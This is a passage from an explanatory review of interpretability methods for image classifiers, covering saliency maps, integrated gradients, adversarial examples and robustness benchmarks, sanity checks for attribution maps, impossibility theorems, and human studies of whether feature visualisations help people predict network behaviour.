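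*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tested explanations of medical classifiers by replacing pixels with the average of the image, with the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and with a fill chosen on medical grounds. The results depended on the fill, and there was no clear way to decide which one to trust. The paper concludes that such tests do not meaningfully measure an explanation's quality in its setting.

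Current guidance for pathology still recommends these methods, with conditions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 studies of AI for microscope slides. It recommends occlusion or RISE to check whether a region marked by another method affects the prediction. It advises against covering the region with black or solid colours, which do not look like tissue, and suggests blurring it, filling it with neighbouring tissue or varying its colour as different stains would. It recommends SHAP only for models whose inputs already mean something to a pathologist, such as counts of glands or cells.

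These fills look more natural, but they can still leave the evidence in place. If a tumour extends beyond the covered region, filling the hole with neighbouring tissue puts tumour back and may not change the classifier's output. Varying the colour tests whether the classifier depends on the stain, not whether it needs the region. Repeating the map with several fills would at least show whether a conclusion depends on the fill, although RISE already takes thousands of runs per slide. Innani and colleagues also recommend reporting at least one gradient-based map alongside one based on covering, and describing where they disagree.

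## How changing pixels alters the predicted class

An occlusion map records what happens when a whole region disappears. One can also ask about changes to individual pixels, many of them too small for a person to notice. People often use a single heatmap to answer three different questions about such changes:

- How fast does the score change when a pixel changes by a tiny amount?
- How much of the score does each pixel account for?
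- What is the smallest change to the image that would make the network predict another class?

If the network were linear, we could answer all of these questions from its weights alone. In the four-pixel network the answers differ, and researchers have developed separate methods for each question.

### Saliency maps from the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear model, S_c(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight shows how much the matching pixel matters for class c. A real network isn't linear, but close to a given photograph I₀ one can replace it with a straight-line approximation, its first-order Taylor expansion:

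S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The terms that don't depend on I can go into a single constant b, which leaves S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b. This has the same form as the linear model, so near I₀ the gradient can stand in for the weights. Each pixel has three gradient entries, one per colour, and the **saliency map** uses the largest of them in absolute value:

M(i, j) = max over colours k of |w(i, j, k)|

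A pixel with the gradient entries 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets 0.05 in the map, the largest absolute value of the three. Because the map drops the sign, it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Computing the map takes one backward pass, though Simonyan and his co-authors averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

They also suggested that the pixels with the largest gradients, where a small change affects the score most, probably lie on the object. To test this, they entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which gives a program five attempts per image to name the object and draw a box around it. Their program used each image's map of gradients to draw the box.

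1. Take the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object, and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background.
2. Model the colours of each group, and use a standard segmentation program to divide the image between them.
3. Keep the largest connected piece of the object and draw a box around it.

The network was trained only on class labels, without bounding boxes. The entry had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with boxes. It did better than the group's entry from the year before, which used boxes with older methods and had an error rate of 50.0%.

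Some of the errors probably occurred because the network named the object wrongly. On validation photographs, its five best guesses left out the correct class 17.7% of the time. If the rate was similar in the challenge, about 65% of the correctly named objects got an acceptable box. The maps clearly contain some information about where objects are. But the colour segmentation also helped place the boxes, and Simonyan and his co-authors didn't report how well the segmentation would do if it started from the centre of each image, where photographers tend to put the object.

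### When the evidence has levelled off

The four-pixel network has the score S = 2·min(1, a + b) + c. For the image (1, 1, 0.5, 0), the gradient is (0, 0, 1, 0), so a saliency map marks only c, although a and b supply 2.0 of the 2.5 points. The gradient is correct, since dimming a slightly leaves the score unchanged, but it doesn't measure how much a and b contributed. The score stops increasing with a and b once their sum reaches 1, an effect called **saturation**.

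A common variant called gradient × input multiplies each gradient entry by the pixel's value. This gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0), which has the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, which both maps fail: if two images differ in only one pixel and have different scores, that pixel should get a share of the difference in score.

Their own method, **integrated gradients**, meets this requirement. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, changes it gradually into the photograph x, and averages the gradient along the way:

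IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a black baseline, the image at stage α is (α, α, 0.5α, 0), so a + b = 2α. The gradient for a and b is 2 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, which averages to 1. Each of these pixels changes by 1, so each gets 1 × 1 = 1. The gradient for c is always 1 and c changes by 0.5, so it gets 0.5. The result is (1, 1, 0.5, 0), which sums to 2.5, the difference between the scores of the photograph and the black image. The values always add up to this difference, a property called **completeness**.

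A program replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Five equal steps give a and b only 0.8 each, for a total of 2.1, and 25 steps give a total of 2.42. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking the total.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, much as an occlusion map depends on the fill value.

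| Baseline | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The factor x_i − x′_i also means that a pixel with the same value in both images gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, a cat's black fur gets zero attribution even if the network recognises the cat by its colour.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but they warn that this isn't enough. One could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, and the map would then partly reflect the microscope. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no information, like a black image or pure noise. They don't choose between the two, but note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

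Even with an agreed baseline, there is more than one way to divide the score. In the example, integrated gradients gives the same values as the Shapley method, which uncovers the pixels in every possible order. For the image (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), however, integrated gradients gives 1.33 to a and 0.67 to b, while the Shapley method gives them 1.5 and 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and call the choice "somewhat subjective".

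Part of the original case for integrated gradients was that it is the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It repairs the claims by adding conditions, for example that the scale used to measure an input should not affect its share of the attribution. The argument that this way of dividing the attribution is the right one therefore depends on accepting those conditions.

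### Changes too small to see

Szegedy and colleagues asked the third question, about the smallest change that alters the prediction. For an image x and a target class l, they looked for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖, subject to: the network assigns x + r to class l, and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1

Finding the smallest change that makes a network predict a chosen class is hard to do exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues used an optimiser that balances the size of the change against the network's error on that class. They took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and altered each one until AlexNet predicted "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps computers usually use. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals. They named such images **adversarial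 examples**.

A linear estimate shows how this is possible. As in the noisy images that plain activation maximisation produces, many tiny changes add up. If every input value changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient sizes. For a 224 by 224 colour image with an average gradient size of 0.01, changing every value by a single brightness step gives

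150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Changing one pixel value from 0 to 1 moves the score by only about 0.01. With two classes, raising the losing class's score by 5.9 multiplies its odds by about 365, enough to overturn odds of 100 to 1 against it.

The direction of each small change is essential. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.015, assuming all the gradient entries are about the same size. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar contrast in two small networks that classified handwritten digits. Targeted changes with an average distortion of about 0.06 made the networks misclassify every digit, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors.

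The estimate does not depend on the network being deep. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, although people had often blamed deep networks in particular.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays about the same over the whole change, which may not hold for larger changes. The predicted class also depends on the other scores. Suppose the four-pixel network has a second class with a fixed score of 1.9. Blacking out c lowers S only to 2.0, so the smallest change that alters the prediction has to dim a and b, even though their gradients at the starting image are zero. If the second class's score is 2 + 5d instead, the easiest way to alter the prediction is to brighten d slightly.

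| Question about the image (1, 1, 0.5, 0) | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to S, from black | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smallest change, rival score 1.9 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Smallest change, rival score 2 + 5d | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | +0.10 |

Pixel d has no effect on S, so both kinds of map give it zero. Yet in the last case it is the best pixel to change. A map of one class's score can't show this. Showing it requires the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which is (0, 0, 1, −5) here.

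### Why networks respond to patterns people can't see

Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial changes made for one network also work on others, which suggests they are not just flaws that one network picked up in training. Digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons also fooled one with layers of 100 neurons 20.3% of the time, while digits altered for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. A fairly large share of the examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different images.

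One influential explanation is that networks rely on **non-robust features**, patterns invisible to people that help to predict the class of ordinary images but don't survive small pixel changes.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a different mechanism. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with each other. In the earlier example of three colours stored in two neurons, a later layer measures red as r − 0.5g − 0.5b, so an attacker can raise the reading for red by removing green and blue. In a large network, an attacker could make small changes to many unrelated features that each overlap slightly with the target, and the combined change would look like noise. The paper concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

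The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that training a network to resist small changes makes it abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On artificial data where the researchers chose in advance which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

### Changing a single pixel

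Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, found that changing one pixel of a large photograph sometimes changes the predicted class, although the linear estimate implies that it hardly ever should. Their search needs only the network's output probabilities, not its gradient. Each candidate is a pixel's position and a new colour, and the program repeatedly combines candidates and keeps those that work better.

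Changing one pixel could change the predicted class for 16.04% of the ImageNet test images and 68.36% of those in a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, so each pixel is a much larger part of the image. The success rate also depends on the test set and the attack conditions. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives rates of 22.6 to 35.2% on the original CIFAR-10, where the attack was more restricted.

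These results are consistent with the estimate, which extrapolated in a straight line from an average gradient, because some pixels have much larger effects than average and some photographs are already close to being classified differently. On ImageNet, the network's average confidence in the new class was only 22.91%, which suggests that many of the changes only narrowly succeeded.

*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to small changes spread across the image may withstand one-pixel changes, and vice versa.

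### How well networks resist small changes now

The main defence is **adversarial training**, which adds adversarial examples to the training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained this way with ordinary ones. Its figures for these networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its figures for the best ordinary networks come from the Papers with Code leaderboards.

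| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change allowed per value | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| Most robust network, ordinary images | 78.80% | 93.6% |
| Most robust network, under attack | 62.12% | 75.28% |
| Best ordinary network, ordinary images | 91.0% | 99.5% |

Even in the most robust ImageNet network, changes of at most four brightness steps can overturn about a fifth of the correct predictions. Adversarial training also lowered the ImageNet networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs by an average of 8.5 points compared with ordinary training of the same architecture. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better results may now be possible.

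Standard attacks matter because researchers have often overestimated their own defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of all but one of 49 defences, in eight cases by more than 30 points. The lowered accuracies are still upper limits, since a better attack could reduce them further. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of the field, says progress has been slow even on small changes to images, which it calls a toy problem.

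Newer systems have the same weakness. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that small changes to an image can mislead language models that take pictures as input, because the changes affect the vision encoder. Randomly transforming the image before the model processes it raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of systems with robust encoders. However, an attacker who knows about the transformations might be able to compensate for them.

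*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and concluded that robustness doesn't necessarily make them categorize images as people would.

### Reading a saliency map as the object's location

Simonyan and his co-authors inferred that the object is probably where small pixel changes affect the class score most. Their localisation result supports this as a rough tendency, but adversarial examples show why the inference is unreliable for an individual map.

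The estimate of 5.9 came from adding up tiny effects over the entire image, including the background. A network can be very sensitive to an image as a whole without being sensitive to any one part of it. The brightest points on a map are then only slightly more influential than thousands of others, but rescaling the map for display makes them stand out. They may lie anywhere in the image, and changing the pixel at one of them would have almost no effect.

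Dark areas are no easier to interpret. The object itself can be dark on the map because its evidence has levelled off, as with a and b. If a and b were a dog's two ears, the map would leave out both ears and mark some weaker clue.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger vision models don't consistently produce maps that locate the object better. A map also scores worse on a localisation test if it correctly marks something other than the object, such as the spoon in the chocolate sauce photograph. Training a network with bounding boxes, as the 2013 winner did, makes more sense for finding the object.

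### Testing whether a map depends on the network

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The map marked the lesions, with positive values around their edges and negative values inside. The researchers concluded that the network focuses on the lesions' boundaries, but a method might mark edges in any photograph, whatever the network has learned.

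In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the original. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, so it can memorise its training images but can't learn any real connection between images and classes. If a map looks the same in either test, it can't be showing what the original network learned.

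Researchers tested several methods on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. One, Grad-CAM, adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, and keeps only the positive values.

| Map | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
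| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outlines remain | Signs change, outlines remain |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, still marks the object |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the test with random weights. These results agree with Nie and colleagues' theory that guided backpropagation largely redraws the photograph. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps.

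The results are mixed because multiplying pixel values such as (0, 0, 0.9, 0.9) by any gradient leaves the zeros unchanged, so the outline of a bright object on a black background survives even if the gradient is random. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the maps before and after randomisation were still similar, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A viewer who sees only the outline of a bird could easily miss this change.

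The plain gradient passes the tests but can still pick out edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area they are all on or all off, so the gradient changes only near an edge.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes another test, devised by Kindermans and colleagues. They add a constant to every input and adjust the network so that its output stays the same, but some maps still change. If we add 1 to every pixel of the four-pixel image and have the network subtract it, the gradient is still (0, 0, 1, 0), but gradient × input gives c a value of 1.5 instead of 0.5.

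### The dispute over randomisation tests

Several researchers agree that a map should depend on the network but say these tests don't measure that dependence well. For example, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes if one compares signed values.

Another objection is that in an ordinary photograph with one object, a map for a random network may mark the object because there is nothing else to mark. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the relevant object for the trained network, and their maps for a random network looked different. This version of the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the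 other. Guided backpropagation therefore seems to depend on training to some extent, even if the dependence hardly shows in photographs of a single object.

Binder and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods. A common way to compare two maps is the structural similarity index, which is low when the maps don't vary together. A method that produced random noise would therefore score extremely well on the test, because its maps would never resemble each other. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their apparent success may be due to that noise.

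Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. Suppose a layer has ten strong activations and ten weak ones, with the strong ones ten times as large. If the next layer's weights are random, then when the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. The regions that matter most to the next layer are therefore usually the same as before. In networks such as ResNet, **skip connections** add a layer's input to its output, so much of the signal bypasses a randomised layer. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

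In their own comparison, they blurred the regions that each map marked as most important and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of the ranking from randomisation. But this test shares the weaknesses of other tests that cover pixels. Blurring an object's outlines probably lowers the class probability whether or not the map depends on the network, so an edge detector would be a useful control.

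Binder and colleagues conclude that randomising the weights should serve only as a yes-or-no test of whether they affect the map at all. This seems right, because a map that stays the same when every weight is random can't explain what the network learned, but a map that changes may be just noise.

Researchers still use the test, but more carefully. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a version that averages the results over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation as one check among others and acknowledges its shortcomings. SplitLRP, one of the methods it tests, gave almost identical maps after the researchers randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a statistical test that compares any finding about a trained network with the same analysis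 of a randomised one, but calls this a low bar.

Simple lists of which methods pass can hide these complications. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) marks integrated gradients as passing both of the original tests, although Adebayo and colleagues had found mixed results. The paper does warn that the outcome depends on the implementation, architecture and dataset.

### What contribution values can't tell us

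An attribution method can depend on the network and still not show how changing a pixel would affect the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, users can't safely infer that brightening a pixel with a high attribution value would raise the score, or that a pixel with a value of zero doesn't matter.

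An image with a single pixel x is enough to see why. Take a black baseline, the image x = 0.5, and two networks:

f(x) = x

g(x) = min(3x, 1 − x)

Suppose two functions, f and g, each take a one-pixel image, and both give 0 for black and 0.5 for the image being explained. A complete attribution method has to divide this difference among the pixels, so it assigns 0.5 to the only pixel in both cases. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises f and lowers g, and you can't tell from the 0.5 which will happen.

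The theorem generalises this to any method that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then a pixel's value depends only on its own function. Suppose a rule uses these values to decide whether a network has a certain behaviour near the image, and it detects at least 70% of the networks that do. Then for some networks without the behaviour, the rule gives a false alarm at least 70% of the time, which is no better than guessing at random.

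The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user cares about, as a black image usually does. The set of possible networks must include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ReLU networks can easily represent. The theorem doesn't apply if one already knows the network is linear.

The result also concerns the worst case, so the networks people train might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks on three collections of small images. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and asked whether brightening the pixel raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than chance at answering these questions. So did the gradient and two other local methods, although these sometimes did much better on tables of data,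 such as wine measurements.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always identifies which inputs matter. A change of 10% can be too large, so the gradient's failure here is consistent with its definition. The experiment is also a hard test, because one pixel rarely has much effect and people usually look at regions. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment doesn't measure how often maps are misleading about them.

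*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When inputs vary together, no ranking that orders every pair of them can be both faithful to each network and stable from one network to another. In the earlier collection of four-pixel images, d is bright whenever c is, so one accurate network could use c and another could use d. A ranking that always puts c above d would be wrong about the second network, while a ranking that is right about each network would change between them. This limits what one can conclude about the task from a single trained network, but not what one can learn about that network.

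To learn how a network responds to a particular change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the network. Suppose a small change to the input changes the output by at most the same amount, and we want to know whether varying a pixel by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs with random values for that pixel detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never give a false alarm. For ten pixels that can vary independently, such as those of a watermark, the same reliability requires about 20,000 runs.

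## Whether the pictures help people predict the network

Running the network on an altered image is the surest way to learn the effect of the alteration, but someone who has learned how the network works from a picture should be able to predict some of these effects without running it. Several groups have tested this by showing people the pictures and asking them to predict an activation or a class.

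### Why researchers ask people to predict

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) starts from linear classifiers, which are usually considered understandable because people can work out their output for a new input. It applies the same standard to other networks, so someone understands a network's rules if they can use them to predict its output on images they haven't seen. Liking an explanation doesn't help on this test. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) measures how people judge a neuron instead of defining "interpretable", because nobody has found necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories.

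A correct prediction can still come from a wrong idea. In the earlier collection of four-pixel images, someone who wrongly thinks the network responds to d will correctly predict that (1, 1, 1, 1) scores higher than (1, 1, 0, 0). We would discover the mistake only if we asked which of c and d we can black out without lowering the score. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, also point out that predicting activations is only one use of the pictures. Predicting them well doesn't tell us whether the pictures help with other tasks, such as comparing two networks.

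### Choosing the photograph that excites a channel

Borowski and colleagues tested channels of InceptionV1. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly excite a channel on one side of the screen and nine that give it very low activations on the other. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the one that excites the channel, so guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

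In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to 50%. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average.

A second experiment with 23 people gave a wider gap, 72% against 91%. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Choosing channels that looked especially easy to interpret, instead of random ones, made no significant difference. When participants saw one exciting image and nothing else, they were right about 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

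The synthetic images therefore help people predict a channel's activation, but photographs help more. Photographs may have an unfair advantage, because the two images in the middle are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is a good reason to use photographs in practice, but it doesn't show that people learn from them what causes the activation, since people can usually choose correctly using a clue that merely accompanies the cause.

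### Choosing the patch that matters

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2021 task to test whether people know what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square filled with the average colour of the pixels it covered. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images that excite the channel and had to pick the copy that excited it more.

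There were five groups of 50 people, recruited online, and each group saw a different kind of reference.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | about 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66 to 67% |

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. The result for the blurred photographs is the most surprising, because those photographs kept only the most important patch sharp, which directly indicated the answer.

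Some simple rules that don't depend on the channel came close to these scores. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered would be right about 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied area. The references therefore added only about four or five points to what someone could score by looking at the photograph alone.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Moving the test from the laboratory to the internet doesn't explain why the photographs lost their advantage, because photographs again led to better scores when the researchers repeated the earlier task online.

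The most likely reason is that both copies in the second task come from the same photograph. In the first task, the two photographs can differ in every respect, so participants can use anything that tends to accompany the channel's preferred pattern, such as the setting or the colours. The two copies share most of these clues, so participants have to know which part of the scene matters.

The low-activation references may also have contributed, since the second task leaves them out. When Borowski and colleagues added them, scores improved more with photographs than with synthetic images. But the references can't be the whole explanation, because even without them, scores were higher with a single exciting photograph than with a single synthetic image.

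The second task also makes a difference harder to detect. Scores ranged from 60% to 68%, compared with about 50% to 92% in the first. The square covers about 16% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, so it could easily hide a dog's eyes and snout together. Someone who knew that the channel responds to snouts would then do no better than someone who thought it responds to eyes. In line with this, people tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation.

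If synthetic images isolate causes, as Olah and colleagues argue, they should have suited this task, and the points above don't explain why they didn't do best. They may be too hard to read. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants found them exhausting to understand, and in the second task people who saw them agreed relatively little about which copy to choose.

### Newer pictures

Both experiments used a method from 2017. Görgün and colleagues tested their newer method, VITAL, which matches the activations of real images, in a study of 58 people. Participants did three things:

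- rated from 1 to 5 how well an image made for a class fits the name of the class
- rated from 1 to 5 how well an image made for a neuron fits the patches that excite the neuron most
- described an image made for a class in their own words, without seeing the name

VITAL got far more ratings of 4 or 5 than the other methods, including MACO, which keeps the strength of each spatial frequency in the image at its average over photographs. For the third task, a language program measured how similar each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, and its 5th percentile was close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

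None of these tasks requires people to predict what the network will do. The first reveals the answer. The second favours images that resemble the top patches, which VITAL uses as its references, so a copy of one of those patches would do very well. The third is the hardest to pass by accident, but an ordinary photograph of the class would also pass. VITAL also did best when Görgün and colleagues used a test in which people choose between options, the kind Fel and colleagues had used to evaluate MACO. The study is good evidence that people can recognise what VITAL's images show, but only weak evidence that the images help people predict what the network will do.

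### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel applied Borowski and colleagues' task to nine networks. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million captioned images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

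With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for all nine networks, and slightly lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than for InceptionV1. Larger networks were therefore no easier to understand, even though they have more neurons and so less need to pack several features into one. For every network, people scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images. With synthetic images, they scored higher for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary ResNet-50, though still much lower than with photographs.

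The researchers then made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same references but chose the two test photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People therefore had trouble even with fairly strong activations, since a photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99% of photographs do. The earlier theorem showed that extreme images can be a poor guide to ordinary activations, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

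That could underrate the pictures if a unit responded to one thing at its very highest activations and to something else at slightly lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate group of very high activations but found a single smooth distribution. This makes a sudden change of behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a polysemantic unit could respond to two kinds of object at overlapping strengths.

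### Getting the answer by elimination

Another weakness of the forced choice is that a participant can get it right without knowing what excites the unit. For example, if all the low-activation references show corn and so does one of the two test photographs, a participant can just pick the other photograph.

To measure how much this matters, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, but replaced the exciting references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs give little or no information about what excites the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored about 50%. The 62 people tested on ResNet-50 scored 60.0%, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, scored 53.6%. Both scores are significantly above chance.

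This undermines comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting what people can score with uninformative references leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

It is also reasonable to correct by dividing each network's gain by the largest gain it could have made, instead of subtracting the starting score. A network that starts at 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one that starts at 53.6% can gain 46.4. ResNet-50 achieved 57.5% of its possible gain and the transformer 56.9%, which is almost the same share. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust small differences in raw scores, but it doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to understand.

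It also affects how to interpret the original scores of 82% and 92%. Borowski and colleagues found scores near 50% without references, but that condition removed both the low-activation and the exciting images, so it couldn't measure how much elimination helped. Three of their participants said the low-activation images were important to their decisions. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images doesn't depend on elimination alone, since it also appeared when people saw only exciting images.

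### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They also used features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, because a neuron can have several meanings. For each feature, a participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it is active.

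In the first task, the participant clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap made by RISE, which covers random parts of the image. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and m the same share for the map's average value. The score is

0.5·p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5·(p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

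For example, if the average value is higher than 60% of the pixels (m = 0.6), a click on a pixel that is higher than 90% of them scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. A click on a pixel with exactly the average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance, but clicks at random positions would average 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.45 in this example. On a map with one small bright spot, m is usually higher and the average score for random clicks is lower, so the scale differs slightly between features.

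In the second task, the participant described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP, the model that matches images with text, measured how well the description fitted the most active parts of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions scored about 0.19 and the best about 0.35. A language program also measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

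The study covered six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The first two networks in the table learned from labelled images. The DINO networks learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

| Network | Click score (out of 100) | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
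| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four newer networks did worse at both tasks than ViT-B, the network of the same size that was trained on labels. The choice of features may have contributed. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers took the three features that mattered most for naming the ImageNet class, and a network trained on labels may have more features that correspond to things people can name.

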